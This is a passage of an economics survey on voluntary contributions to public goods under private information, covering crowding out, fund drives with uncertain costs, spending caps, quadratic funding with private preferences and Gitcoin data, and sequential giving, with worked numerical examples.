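| Incomes | Concave (a = 3/4, b = 1/4) | Straight (a = b = 1/2) | Convex (a = 1/4, b = 3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1.5 or 2, equally likely | 0.499026 | 0.5 | 0.501148 |
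| 1 or 2, equally likely | 0.498538 | 0.5 | 0.501721 |

The differences go in the predicted directions, but the largest is about a third of one percent, so the example is interesting for their sign rather than their size. In the original model, an equalising redistribution of known incomes never raises voluntary provision, but with private incomes and concave strategies, a policy that makes each person's income less risky raises it.

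Larger effects appear in a simulation with payoffs outside the linear class. With the payoff x^(3/4)·G^(1/2), the expected gift rises from 0.3760 to 0.3842 as the chance of the middle income falls from 90% to 10%. With x^(5/4)·G², the expected gift falls from 0.6647 to 0.6465. The paper labels the first strategy concave and the second convex, which would contradict its theorem. But the gifts it lists for the three incomes show that the first is convex and the second concave, which agrees with the theorem.

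### State funding that displaces gifts

Neutrality implies that a government may have no effect when it taxes the people who already give to a public good and spends the money on that good. In the earlier example, with incomes of 1 or 2 and payoff x·G, if the state taxes each person 0.1 and puts the 0.2 into the public good, a poor person gives 0.15 and a rich one 0.65. Each gives 0.1 less than before, so private consumption and the total amount of the public good stay the same. Economists call this one-for-one crowding out of private gifts.

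The tax has an effect once it is larger than somebody's gift. At 0.4 per person, the poor stop giving, the rich give 0.32, and the average total rises from 1 to 1.12. The state puts in 0.8, and gifts fall by 0.68. Crowding out is also partial if the state taxes only people who never give, because the tax doesn't change the donors' incomes.

Barbieri and Malueg prove these results for lump-sum taxes, then show that crowding out can exceed one for one if the tax is proportional to income. In their example with three equally likely incomes, the state again spends 0.2, which it expects to raise with a tax rate of one fifteenth. It covers any shortfall and keeps any surplus, so its spending is certain. A proportional tax amounts to a lump-sum tax plus a reduction in income risk. The lump-sum part has no effect on the size of the public good while everyone keeps giving, but the reduction in risk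 lowers gifts if strategies are convex. Gifts then fall by 0.2003, so the public good is smaller than without the state's spending. With concave strategies, gifts fall by 0.1997.

The excess is tiny, and the example does not suggest that a real government would notice it. But it shows that crowding out can exceed one for one, which matters for how researchers interpret estimates. Payne and Smith's review of the empirical work on inequality and giving, which the same paper cites, finds effects in both directions and some results with no detectable effect. The model is consistent with all of them because the sign of the effect depends on the curvature of the strategies. For the same reason, such findings can hardly count against the model unless somebody measures the curvature separately.

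The method also applies when people give up different amounts of private consumption to make the same contribution, as when some volunteers are more skilled than others. Suppose that incomes are uniform between 0 and 1, the payoff is x·G, and the private cost of contributing one unit is uniform between 1 − d and 1 + d. With two people, each contributes (w − cK)/(2c), where c is their own unit cost and K is the other's average contribution, or nothing if that is negative. The expected contribution rises from 0.172 when d is close to zero to 0.189 when d is 0.5, because people with low unit costs increase their contributions by more than the others reduce theirs. Barbieri and Malueg work through a similar case and report a smaller rise, to 0.1742, but their equation includes the unit cost in the budget and omits it from the trade-off between giving a little more and keeping a little more.

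### A fixed-cost project whose cost is uncertain

The algebra used for private incomes also solves a version of the fund drive in which the project's cost is fixed but donors do not know it when they pledge, perhaps because the builders have not yet bid. Nitzan and Romano introduced this uncertainty in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, where everyone knows the donors' values. Barbieri and Malueg combined it with private values and refunds.

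Let the cost be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and C, where C is at least as large as the donors' highest possible total value. Pledges that add up to G then cover the cost with probability G/C. If Ann's value is v, she pledges x and she expects Ben to pledge K on average, her expected gain is

(v − x)(x + K)/C.

Apart from the constant C, this is her payoff in the game with private incomes. Her value replaces her income, her gain from a successful project replaces private consumption, and the chance of success replaces the public good. She pledges (v − K)/2, or nothing if that is negative, and the equilibrium is unique for any number of donors and any independent distributions of values.

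With a known cost, the same donors had a range of equilibria, because Ann's chance of success jumped at the exact amount that, added to a given pledge from Ben, covered the cost. When the cost is uncertain and uniform, each extra cent raises the chance of success equally, so there are no such jumps. For two donors, Barbieri and Malueg prove that the equilibrium is unique for any cost distribution that starts at zero and makes higher costs no more likely than lower ones. They show that if Ben changes his pledges by some amount, Ann's best reply changes by less, and likewise for Ben's reply to Ann, so there cannot be two different equilibria.

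Even when the equilibrium is unique, the donors can still fail to fund a project worth building. Suppose that both values are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the earlier fund drive, and that the cost is uniform between 0 and 2. Each donor's average pledge is then 3 − 2√2, or about 0.172, and a donor whose value is below this average pledges nothing. The project is worth building 50% of the time but goes ahead only 17% of the time.

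Hardly any of this loss comes from private values. If Ann and Ben knew each other's values, they would provide the project 18% of the time. In the game with a known cost, a donor who gave less could cause the project to fail, which limited free riding. An uncertain cost weakens that limit, because giving a little less only slightly lowers the chance of success.

Barbieri and Malueg also conclude that free riding is the main source of the loss, but one of their arguments is doubtful. They argue that donors pledge more when they are unsure of each other's values, based on a comparison of three distributions with the same mean. The average pledge is 0.167 if both values are certain to be 0.5, 0.172 if they are uniform, and 0.2 if each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. This shows that pledges rise as values become more varied, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the values. When values are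 0 or 1, the two pledges together average 0.417 if the donors can see each other's values and 0.4 if they cannot.

A unique equilibrium also lets us compare designs of a fund drive. Suppose the organiser lets donors pledge only a fixed amount b or nothing. In the uniform example, the best choice is b = 0.414, which donors pledge if their value is above 0.586. The average pledge is then 0.172, the same as under free choice, and every other b raises less. The results of experiments such as Cadsby and Maynes's, in which free choice raised more than all-or-nothing contributions, may therefore depend on the amount the experimenters fixed.

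When the cost is uniformly distributed, the equilibrium is never interim incentive efficient, the efficiency standard for private information, whatever the distribution of values and however many donors there are. The result is less clear when the cost is known.

These results require that the cost could fall anywhere from zero to more than the donors would ever pay, and few organisers are that uncertain about what their project will cost. With known values, the very small amounts of uncertainty that Nitzan and Romano considered can also leave a single undominated equilibrium (one that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone), but only for some distributions.

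### Income and spending caps

"Budget" can mean either an income or a spending cap. In the model of Bergstrom and colleagues, income is what a person divides between private and public use, and a person with less of it gives less because each dollar kept is worth more. Income never acts as a binding limit on giving, since nobody wants to give away everything. A rich person in the example gives 0.75 out of 2. A *spending cap* is a hard limit on payments, such as the cash in an account or the sum a committee has authorised. Up to that limit, each dollar paid lowers the payoff by one dollar. In *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents* (2011), the payoff falls steadily with the payment until the payment exceeds the budget, then drops to minus infinity. Harsanyi used the same device to represent limits on players' actions as part of their payoffs.

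In the fund drive with refunds and a known cost of 1, let each donor have a private value and a private cap, all independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A type is now a pair of numbers. Equal shares are still an equilibrium, in which a donor pledges 1/2 if both the value and the cap are at least 1/2 and nothing otherwise. Each donor pledges with probability 1/4, so the project goes ahead with probability 1/16, compared with 1/4 without caps.

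Donors who can afford their share behave as before, since Ann gains from pledging 1/2 whenever her value is above 1/2, however small Ben's chance of pledging. A lack of money explains only part of the loss. In a quarter of all cases, the values total at least 1 and so do the caps, but equal shares fund the project in only a quarter of those cases. Unequal shares do worse. If Ann's share is s, the project is funded with probability s²(1 − s)², the square of its probability without caps. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it is funded about 2.6% of the time.

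Without refunds, caps also change the behaviour of people who can pay. In the example where the project costs 1.5, both donors might be known to value it at 1, but each be able to pay 0.75 only with probability q. It makes no difference to Ann whether Ben cannot pay or does not want the project, so the earlier calculation applies. If q is below 0.75, both give nothing because they doubt that the other can pay, even though each knows that the other wants the project.

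Published models of private caps in funding games appear to be few. The closest is probably Konrad and Morath (2021), *Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets*. Each member of a group has a fixed budget that only that member knows, and the group needs a given total for a public good. But members cannot save their money. Whatever they don't contribute, they can only spend on a contest within the group. In one kind of equilibrium both members contribute, and in another a volunteer pays the whole cost. For some parameters both kinds exist, so private caps alone do not determine which equilibrium is played.

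Damle, Padala and Gujar (2022), in *Combinatorial Civic Crowdfunding with Budgeted Agents*, study several projects funded by donors with private valuations and limited budgets. They assume that everyone knows the total budget and the total valuation of each project, and they look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, so their model is not Bayesian. It does show how budget caps can affect a funding rule that works well without them. They start from Robertas Zubrickas's rule, under which donors to a failed project get their money back and divide a bonus in proportion to their pledges.

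Suppose that Ann and Ben each value a project at 0.6, that it costs 1 and that the bonus is 0.2. Each pledges 0.5 and gains 0.1. Neither gains by pledging slightly less, because the project would fail and they would earn just under half of the bonus. Now let Ann's cap be 0.4 and Ben's 1. Together they can afford the project, but Ben would have to pay 0.6 and would gain nothing. If he pledges 0.59 instead, the project fails and he collects about 0.119 of the bonus. The closer his pledge gets to 0.6, the more he collects, but at 0.6 the project succeeds and he gets no bonus. He therefore has no best pledge, and the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Damle and colleagues prove that such cases can arise under any bonus scheme that rewards larger pledges, even when the total budget would pay for every project. If, in addition, every donor can afford the pledge they would make without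 a cap (0.5 in the example), all projects succeed.

Most work on private budgets concerns selling rather than giving. *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents*, for example, covers auctions and similar sales in which the designer knows the distributions of buyers' values and budgets. These results do not carry over directly, because a buyer in an auction can be outbid by richer rivals, whereas Ann would like Ben to be as rich as possible.

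### Unequal endowments in the laboratory

Chan, Moir and colleagues (1999), in *Heterogeneity and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, tested neutrality and the effect of limited information. Fixed groups of three decided how much to give to a public good with nonlinear payoffs. The experimenters varied whether members had the same endowments and preferences, how much information they had and whether they could communicate. The theory of Bergstrom and colleagues predicted that, without communication, differences in endowments and preferences would not affect total contributions. John Ledyard, in a 1995 survey of public-goods experiments, had conjectured that limited information would raise contributions, that differences between people would lower them, and that the two together would have a positive effect.

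Limited information lowered contributions by a small but statistically significant amount, while differences between members raised them overall. Both results went against Ledyard's conjecture, but limited information and differences between members did have the positive interaction he expected. Based on these results, Chan and colleagues rejected neutrality.

The rejection is only partial. Without communication, the case the theory describes, neither unequal endowments nor different preferences alone had much effect on contributions. Contributions rose substantially only when members differed in both. With communication, the pattern was reversed. A theory in which only total income matters can explain why unequal endowments alone had little effect. It can't explain why contributions rose when unequal endowments were added to different preferences, unless the inequality had stopped some members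 from giving.

The small effect of information is consistent with the calculations above, in which hiding incomes or values changes the average total little or not at all. This support is weak, because the equilibrium with private incomes describes people who decide once, while members of a group that stays together can learn from each other's gifts who has more to give.

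## Quadratic funding with private preferences

Sponsors can offset free riding by matching donors' gifts. Many employers match their staff's donations dollar for dollar, and New York City has matched small donations to candidates for city office six to one. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, consider such ratios largely arbitrary and derive a matching rule from economic theory.

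Under their rule, *quadratic funding*, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts. If donor i gives cᵢ, the project's funding is

F = (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)².

A government or philanthropist provides a matching fund, which pays the difference between F and the sum of the gifts. If one person gives 4 dollars, the project receives 4 and the fund pays nothing. If two people give 2 dollars each, the project receives 8, and if four people give 1 dollar each, it receives 16. With ten equal gifts, the fund pays 90% of the total.

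### Known preferences

Incomes play no part in this model. Donor i's payoff is vᵢ(F) − cᵢ, where vᵢ(F) is the dollar value donor i gets from a project with funding F. Each extra dollar of funding adds value, but less than the one before.

An extra dollar of funding benefits everyone, so funding is at its best level when the donors' marginal benefits, meaning what the next dollar is worth to each of them, add up to $1. In ordinary giving, each donor stops when the next dollar is worth $1 to them alone. If two people give, their marginal benefits then add up to $2, so the project gets too little.

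To see what changes under quadratic funding, write sᵢ for the square root of donor i's gift and S for the sum of these square roots, so that F = S². Ann's payoff is then v(S²) − s². Raising s slightly increases her benefit at the rate 2S·v′(F) and her cost at the rate 2s, where v′ is her marginal benefit. At her best gift the two are equal, so

v′(F) = s/S.

If the square root of Ann's contribution is a quarter of S, the sum of all donors' square roots, an extra cent from her raises the project's funding by 4 cents. She keeps giving until an extra dollar of funding is worth 25 cents to her. Likewise, every other donor's marginal benefit equals their share of S. The shares add up to 1, so the marginal benefits do too, and the funding is efficient.

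Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, compare rules that raise each gift to some power below 1, add the results, and raise the sum to the reciprocal of that power. When everyone gives, the project gets too little money if the power is above 1/2 and too much if it is below 1/2, so among these rules only the square root can provide the right amount.

Suppose that Ann and Ben each get a benefit of β·ln F from the project, where the weight β measures how much each cares. A donor's marginal benefit is β/F, so efficient funding equals the sum of the two weights. If both weights are 1, each gives 0.5, the fund adds 1 and the project receives 2. If Ben's weight is 2, Ann gives 0.33, Ben gives 1.33, and the fund brings the total to 3.

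This argument assumes that donors don't pay for the matching fund. If they pay for it through taxes and take this into account when they give, the project can receive too little. Buterin and colleagues expect this underfunding to matter less when a philanthropist provides the fund, or when each project benefits only a small part of the population.

### Donors who know only their own benefit

Buterin and colleagues assumed complete information but thought that their results did not rely heavily on it. They listed allowing for donors' private information as an advantage of their rule over earlier funding rules that require everyone to know everyone's preferences. But their proof adds up conditions that all contain the same F, which donors cannot know when they give if they do not know the others' preferences.

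Freitas and Maldonado model this as a Bayesian game. Each donor has a finite list of possible types, which determine the benefit function, and all donors share a common prior. Their equilibrium is the usual Bayesian one, in which each type's gift maximises

E[vᵢ(F) | θᵢ] − cᵢ(θᵢ),

where θᵢ is the donor's type and E[… | θᵢ] is the average over the others' types given that type. The gift is outside the average because the donor pays it for certain.

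They prove that an equilibrium exists whenever benefits rise with funding and each extra dollar is worth less than the last, with its value eventually falling towards zero. Under these assumptions, every type has a single best gift, which changes without jumps as the others' gifts change. There is also some amount A such that if nobody gives more than A, nobody's best gift exceeds A. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one set of gifts in which every type's gift is a best reply to the others.

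Each donor's best gift now satisfies sᵢ = E[v′ᵢ(F)·S | θᵢ], which balances the donor's costs and benefits on average. The marginal benefits at the realized funding level therefore need not add up to 1.

In the logarithmic example, let each weight be 1 or 2 with equal chance, independently, and let each donor see only their own. Write a for the square root of the gift from a donor of weight 1, and b for that of a donor of weight 2. The logarithm simplifies the condition to "weight times the average of 1/S", so

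a = ½·[1/(2a) + 1/(a + b)] and b = 1/(a + b) + 1/(2b).

The solution is a ≈ 0.666 and b ≈ 1.055, which corresponds to gifts of about 0.44 and 1.11.

| Weights | Probability | Efficient funding | Funding with private weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.77 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 2.96 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 4.45 |

The project gets too little when both donors care little and too much when both care a lot. A donor of weight 1 would give 0.5 if they knew the other also had weight 1, but with private weights they give only 0.44, because the other may care more and give more. A donor of weight 2 would give 1 if they knew the other also had weight 2, but they give 1.11, because the other may care less. The errors follow the same pattern in the example with private incomes.

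Private preferences can also lead quadratic funding to support projects that should receive nothing. Freitas and Maldonado prove that the rule is inefficient whenever the efficient level is zero for some combinations of types and positive for others. Suppose the benefit to each of two donors is β·ln(1 + F), and β is 0.4 or 2 with equal probability. If both donors have 0.4, even the first dollar of funding is worth only 80 cents to them together. But each gives about 0.025, because the other might have a β of 2, and a small gift attracts a large match when the other gift is large. The project ends up with about 0.10.

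### The case in which private preferences do no harm

The logarithm is the case η = 1 in a family of benefit functions where a donor's marginal benefit is β/F^η. The exponent η (eta) is the elasticity. When funding F rises by 1%, marginal benefit falls by about η%.

Within this family, the best gift satisfies

sᵢ = βᵢ · E[S^(1−2η) | θᵢ].

If η = 1/2, the exponent is zero and the average equals 1 whatever the others do, so each donor gives the square of their weight. Ann's payoff is then 2β(s_A + s_B) − s_A², so Ben's gift raises her payoff but does not change which gift is best for her. Funding is the square of the total weight, which is the efficient level. With weights of 1 or 2, the gifts are 1 or 4, and the project receives 4, 9 or 16, as it would if the donors knew each other's weights.

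When others give more, the match on Ann's own gift increases, but extra funding becomes less valuable to her because the project already has more. These effects cancel at η = 1/2. Above 1/2 the second effect is stronger, so she gives less, and below 1/2 she gives more.

Freitas and Maldonado prove that when all donors share the same η, every combination of types is possible and at least one donor's weight is uncertain, quadratic funding is ex post efficient only at η = 1/2. Their proof that it is inefficient at other values explains the last row of the table. Suppose an efficient equilibrium existed for some η above 1/2, and every donor turned out to have the highest possible weight. At least one other donor might have had a lower weight, so the donors expected less funding than there turns out to be. Since they give more when they expect less, their gifts add up to too much, which contradicts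 efficiency. For η below 1/2, the same argument shows that the project gets too little when every donor has the highest weight.

Outside this family, efficiency is still very rare. Even if only Ann has private information, efficiency requires the others' combined marginal benefit to be proportional to 1/√F at every funding level that is efficient for one of her types, and there is no reason to expect this of ordinary benefit functions.

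### Up to 200 donors

Freitas and Maldonado measure the loss in two ways. The absolute loss is the average net benefit that donors forgo compared with efficient funding. The relative loss divides this by the loss under a planner who knows only the distribution of types and therefore always provides the same amount. In the example with logarithmic benefits, that amount is 3. If the unit of money is 1,000 dollars, the average loss is 85 dollars under the planner and about 10 dollars under quadratic funding, so the relative loss is 11%.

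They then computed equilibria for groups of up to 200 donors with weights of 1 or 2 and four values of η. The table shows how the results changed as the group grew, along with a calculation for large groups that explains the pattern.

| η | Rise in efficient funding if total weight is 1% higher | Rise in quadratic funding | Relative loss in large groups | Absolute loss as the group grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
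| 0.25 | 4% | 2% | 0.25 | Rises faster and faster |
| 0.499 | 2% | 2% | Almost 0 | Rises roughly in proportion |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 | Levels off |
| 1.5 | 0.67% | 2% | 4 | Eventually falls |

In a large group, all donors face nearly the same uncertainty about S, so each donor's square root is roughly their weight times a common number. S is then proportional to the group's total weight, and funding is proportional to the square of the total weight. If the total weight is 1% above average, funding rises by about 2% whatever η is, while efficient funding rises by 1/η percent and the planner's funding does not change. Losses grow with the square of the error, so the ratio of quadratic funding's loss to the planner's tends to (2η − 1)².

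This formula agrees with the simulations. At η = 1.5 and close to 200 donors, quadratic funding loses nearly four times as much as the planner. Donors reveal some information about their preferences, but the rule responds to it so strongly that ignoring it would be better. In large groups, the relative loss exceeds 1 whenever η is above 1.

According to the paper's abstract, inefficiency increases with population size. This is true of the relative loss in all four cases, but at η = 1.5 the absolute loss shrinks, possibly to zero, once the group is large enough. Freitas and Maldonado contrast their results with quadratic voting, in which people buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number bought. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved that the outcome of quadratic voting becomes efficient in large populations even when preferences are private.

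Uncertainty about one donor does much less damage. In another set of calculations, one donor's weight was known and the other's was 1 or 2. For η = 1 and η = 0.25, quadratic funding's loss was 5% to 11% of the planner's, whatever the probability of each weight. The absolute loss was greatest when the two weights were about equally likely and fell to zero as either became certain.

### Which alternative to compare it with

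The loss is small if η is close to 1/2. By the formula for large groups, it is 4% of the planner's loss at η = 0.4 or 0.6, and 25% at 0.75. Freitas and Maldonado therefore suggest measuring how much donors change their gifts in response to others, since a weak response indicates that the rule is close to efficient. Their value of 1.5 comes from research on private consumption, and they present it only as a possibility for public goods. Their paper gives no estimate for an actual public good.

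Freitas (2023), in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, argued that the result under incomplete information removes the main reason for adopting the rule. A second reply, from one reader, was that it matters more whether quadratic funding improves on no coordination at all. Freitas broadly agreed, but pointed out that people prefer the rule to simple one-for-one matching mainly because of the claim that it is fully efficient.

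In the two-donor example, quadratic funding does much better than ordinary giving. With private weights and no matching fund, donors of weight 1 give 0.36 and donors of weight 2 give 1.28, so the project receives 0.72, 1.64 or 2.56. The average loss is 503 dollars, compared with about 10 under quadratic funding, even counting the matching money as a cost. The gap widens with more donors. If 100 donors with logarithmic benefits know each other's weights, ordinary giving provides at most 2, the largest single weight, while the efficient level averages 150.

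But the planner's fixed grant, with a loss of 85 dollars, also does much better than ordinary giving. A sponsor who can afford the matching fund for a large group can usually afford to pay for the project directly, since the fund supplies nearly all the money. For such a sponsor, quadratic funding is mostly a way to find out how much to spend, so the relevant comparison is with the planner's grant. However, the planner needs to know the distribution of preferences, while in the Bayesian equilibrium of quadratic funding the donors need to know it and the organiser does not.

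### A limited matching fund

The required match grows roughly with the square of the number of donors, so real funds soon run short. Buterin and colleagues propose paying only a fraction α of the full match. In a large group, funding then stops when marginal benefits add up to about 1/α instead of 1. If α is 0.1, the next dollar would still be worth about 10 dollars to the group.

The fraction depends on everybody's gifts, so donors have to guess it too. Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, shows that a variant can divide a limited fund efficiently between projects when donors have full information. The organiser distributes only the fund and keeps the gifts for later rounds. Pasquini notes that without full information, donors would have to learn the community's preferences as they go, and that some might add less to their favourite project than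 they paid.

### Gifts on Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that finances open-source software, has run funding rounds with a limited version of quadratic funding. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, analysed two rounds from late 2020. In the first, 1,234 people gave to 249 projects. The median gift was 4.75 DAI, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar, and 80% of gifts were below 10 DAI. By the end of that round, the full match would have cost about 12 times the available fund in one of the main categories and about 20 times in two others. In the next round, it would have cost about 120 times the fund in one category.

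Donors could see each project's total and an estimate of what their own gift would add to its match. Pasquini found that they gave less as the ratio of required to available funds rose. Among gifts to the same project, an increase of 10 in the ratio was associated with a fall of 0.31 in the square root of a gift, which averaged 2.83. The relationship was absent in one of the four categories, and the ratio and the project together explained only about 3% of the variation in gifts.

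This does not reveal η. With a limited fund, each donor's best gift falls as the round goes on, because later gifts attract a smaller match. If a project's share of the fund stays constant, the condition for the best gift implies that the gift's square root should fall by about half or more when the ratio rises from 5 to 20, for any η. The estimate implies a fall of about 16%. Donors therefore seem to respond in the predicted direction but by much less than predicted, although early and late donors may also differ in other ways.

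A change in the fund is, in principle, a cleaner test. On 23 September 2020, Gitcoin unexpectedly raised the fund by 25% in three of the four categories, but gifts there did not rise significantly compared with the fourth. Pasquini explains that the extra money hardly changed the ratio, because the required match kept growing. The test was also too imprecise to detect a response of the expected size. Even at a ratio of 20, a 25% larger fund would lower the ratio only to 16. By Pasquini's estimate, this would raise the square root of a gift by about 0.12, while the standard errors were around 0.4.

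Donors may not calculate best replies. In Freitas's example, 1,000 people each give a dollar and the project receives 1 million dollars. If one person gives 2 dollars instead, the project receives over 800 dollars more. Few people could work out their best gift in such a game, and Freitas expects many to give what feels right and hope for a good match.

Such habits complicate the proposal to test for efficiency by checking whether donors respond to each other. Donors may not respond either because η = 1/2, so their best gift never changes, or because they follow a rule of thumb instead of optimising. Suppose Ann and Ben have logarithmic benefits and each gives what they would give if nobody else did, which is 1 or 2 depending on their weight. Neither responds to the other, but the project receives 4, 5.8 or 8, about twice the efficient amount in each case.

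The model also assumes that donors act separately and care only about their own benefit. If Ann and Ben both have a weight of 1 and each values the other's benefit as much as their own, they behave like donors of weight 2 and the project receives 4 instead of 2. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that any such concern for others leads to too much funding, even when donors know each other's preferences. When the fund is limited, the excess leaves less for other projects. Six of the eight volunteer managers of Gitcoin rounds they interviewed said that the rule favoured the most popular projects too much.

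Donors can also trade favours. Two project founders who each split their money between both projects attract a match that neither would get alone. Each would do better by accepting the other's gift and returning nothing, so in a single round the exchange should break down. Pasquini shows that repeated rounds can sustain it, and finds that about 20% of the gifts that project teams made to other projects were returned. This figure does not measure collusion, because teams may have given to projects they valued. Miller and colleagues designed a modified rule for donors who are connected to each other, and Gitcoin used it in 89% of the funding rounds between its introduction and their 2025 report.

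## Contributions made one after another

In every game so far, donors decided without seeing each other's gifts. Many fund drives instead announce gifts as they arrive, and some open by publishing one large donation. An early gift then adds to the fund and gives later donors information about the person who made it.

### Free riding on the next donor

Suppose a public good can be provided at any size, and a dollar kept is always worth a dollar to each donor. The first dollar spent on the good is worth 4 dollars to Ann, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero when the total is 100. When the total is G, the next dollar is worth 4(1 − G/100) to her, so if she were the only donor she would stop at 75. For Ben, the first dollar spent is worth 2.50 dollars and the value also falls steadily to zero at 100, so he would stop at 60 if he were the only donor. The economist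 Hal Varian, who analysed such games in 1994, called these amounts *standalone contributions*.

If Ann and Ben know all this and give at the same time, Ann gives 75 and Ben gives nothing. She would prefer that Ben fund the good, but if he gave 60 she would want to add 15, and he would then want to give less.

If Ann gives first and Ben sees her gift, he will bring the total up to 60 whenever she leaves it lower, so any gift of hers below 60 just replaces his money. If she gives nothing, she gets a good worth 168 dollars to her for free. If she gives 75, her net gain is 112.50 dollars. She therefore gives nothing, and the total falls from 75 to 60. Moving first lets her commit to giving nothing, even though she would want to give more if she had a second chance.

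Ann free rides only if Ben would contribute enough on his own. If his standalone contribution were only 10, giving nothing would be worth 38 to her, so she would pay the 75 herself. Varian proved that, even for general payoffs, the total given in sequence is never higher than the total given simultaneously.

He also asked which donor would pay more to go first. Going first rather than second is worth 55.50 to Ann and about 72 to Ben, so Ben would outbid her. In general, the donor who wants the good less bids more, because free riding is worth more when the other donor gives more. The auction then preserves the larger total, since Ben gives nothing and Ann gives 75.

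*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) tested this two-person game in the laboratory and found that donors gave less in total when they gave in sequence than when they gave simultaneously, as Varian predicted. The split between the two donors did not match the theory. Some second donors punished a low first gift by giving less than would have been best for themselves, and first donors gave more as a result.

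### Beliefs after an observed gift

When values are private and gifts are visible, an equilibrium has to specify what donors infer from the gifts they see. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a strategy for every player and a belief about the others' types at every point where a player moves. At each of these points, the player's strategy must maximise expected payoff from then on, given the belief and the other players' strategies. Beliefs must follow from the prior, the strategies and the observed gifts by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies.

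The first condition rules out empty threats. In the game with known values, suppose Ben plans to give nothing whatever Ann does, and Ann gives 75. This is a Nash equilibrium, because 75 is Ann's best reply and Ben has no reason to add to her contribution. But if Ann gave nothing, Ben would do better to give 60, so his plan fails the first condition. The only equilibrium outcome left is the one in which Ann free rides.

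To illustrate the second condition, suppose half of all donors care a lot. These donors make a large first gift 60% of the time and no gift otherwise, while donors who care little never give first. After a large gift, Ben is sure that Ann cares a lot. After no gift, the probability that she does falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. Bayes' rule does not apply to a gift that no type would make, so the equilibrium can assign any belief after such a gift. Refinements of the concept restrict these beliefs.

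### An early donor who does not know what comes next

In Varian's model, the first donor can free ride safely because she knows what the second will do. Bag and Roy (2011), in *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information*, showed that when donors' valuations are private, the expected total can be higher if they contribute in sequence than if they contribute simultaneously, because early donors, unsure what later donors will do, are more cautious about free riding.

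Suppose each donor's standalone contribution is either 75 dollars (high-value) or 10 dollars (low-value), with equal chance and independently of the other donors. The first dollar contributed is worth 4 dollars to a high-value donor and about 1.11 dollars to a low-value one. For both, the value of an additional dollar falls to zero when total contributions reach 100 dollars.

If Ann and Ben give at the same time, each gives 50 with a high value and nothing with a low value, so Ben's gift averages 25. If Ann has a high value and gives 50, her next dollar is worth 4(1 − 0.75) = 1 to her on average, so she stops there. If she has a low value, her first dollar is worth 0.83 to her on average, so she gives nothing.

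When Ann gives first, Ben tops the total up to 75 if his value is high and to 10 if it is low. If Ann has a high value, her first 10 dollars only replace his. Beyond that, an extra dollar increases the total only if Ben's value is low, which happens half the time. She therefore gives until half of 4(1 − G/100) equals 1, which is again at G = 50. Her expected payoff is 118.75, compared with 112.75 if she gives nothing. If she has a low value, she gives nothing.

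| Ann's value (first) | Ben's value (second) | Total, private values, at once | Total, private values, in sequence | Total, known values, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| High | Low | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Low | High | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| *Average* | | *50* | *52.5* | *58.75* |

If values were known, a high-value Ann would give nothing when Ben's value was high and 75 when it was low. Since she doesn't know his value, she gives 50 in both cases. Contributing in sequence also helps because Ben can see how much is still needed. Two high-value donors no longer give more than the drive needs, and a high-value Ben no longer stops at 50 when Ann has given nothing.

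The gain is small and easy to reverse. Suppose the low standalone contribution is 20 instead of 10. A high-value Ann then risks less by giving nothing, so she free rides and gets 129.75 on average. The average total from sequential gifts falls to 47.5, while the total from simultaneous gifts stays at 50.

Bag and Roy assume that donors have independent private values and that a dollar kept is worth a dollar. Donors care about the total given, not their own part in it, and the good has no minimum size. Bag and Roy allow any number of donors and fairly general distributions of values. According to Barbieri and Malueg, the proof puts an upper bound on what donors give when they give simultaneously, instead of solving that game in full.

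A bound of this kind is easy to derive when the value of the next dollar falls linearly and every type gives something in the simultaneous game. Each donor's gift plus the others' expected gifts then equals that donor's standalone contribution, so the expected total equals the average standalone contribution. In the sequential game, the last donor brings the total to at least their own standalone contribution, so the expected total is at least as high, and it is higher if earlier donors sometimes give more than the last donor would alone. In the example, low-value donors give nothing in the simultaneous game, so the bound fails, and sequential giving raises more only because of Ann's 50.

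The shape of the benefit also affects whether giving in sequence raises more or less than giving simultaneously. Suppose benefits are logarithmic, as in the discussion of quadratic funding, with weights of 1 or 2 and no matching fund. The value of the next dollar rises steeply as the total approaches zero, so donors who give simultaneously guard against a partner who gives little, and the total averages 1.64. If Ann gives first, she gives nothing whatever her weight, because Ben will then give at least 1. The total is Ben's weight, which averages 1.5.

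Shi, Fabrizi and Lippert (2025), in *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, used the comparison to advise a fundraiser who faces two donors and can disclose or withhold gifts as they come in. Disclosing gifts raises more when high values are common or far above low ones, and otherwise withholding them does. The example is consistent with the effect of the gap between values, since narrowing the gap between 75 and 10 reversed the ranking.

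Whether a donor prefers to give first or second also depends on the donor's value. In the original example, a high-value donor expects 118.75 from going first and 137.50 from going second, while a low-value donor expects about 31 from going first and 21 from going second. If donors chose when to give, their timing would therefore reveal something about their values before anyone saw an amount.

Donors may also give more than once. Bag and Roy (2008), in *Repeated Charitable Contributions under Incomplete Information*, studied a two-stage fundraising drive and found that, under certain conditions, announcing the first-stage gifts raises the expected total. In their model, people add to an earlier gift because they have learned what others gave.

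### Waiting for somebody else

A donor who can give later may wait to see whether others give first. Gradstein (1992), in *Time Dynamics and Incomplete Information in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, found that in a finite population with private information, this delay causes inefficiency in addition to the usual underprovision. In an infinite population the delay may disappear, but underprovision remains.

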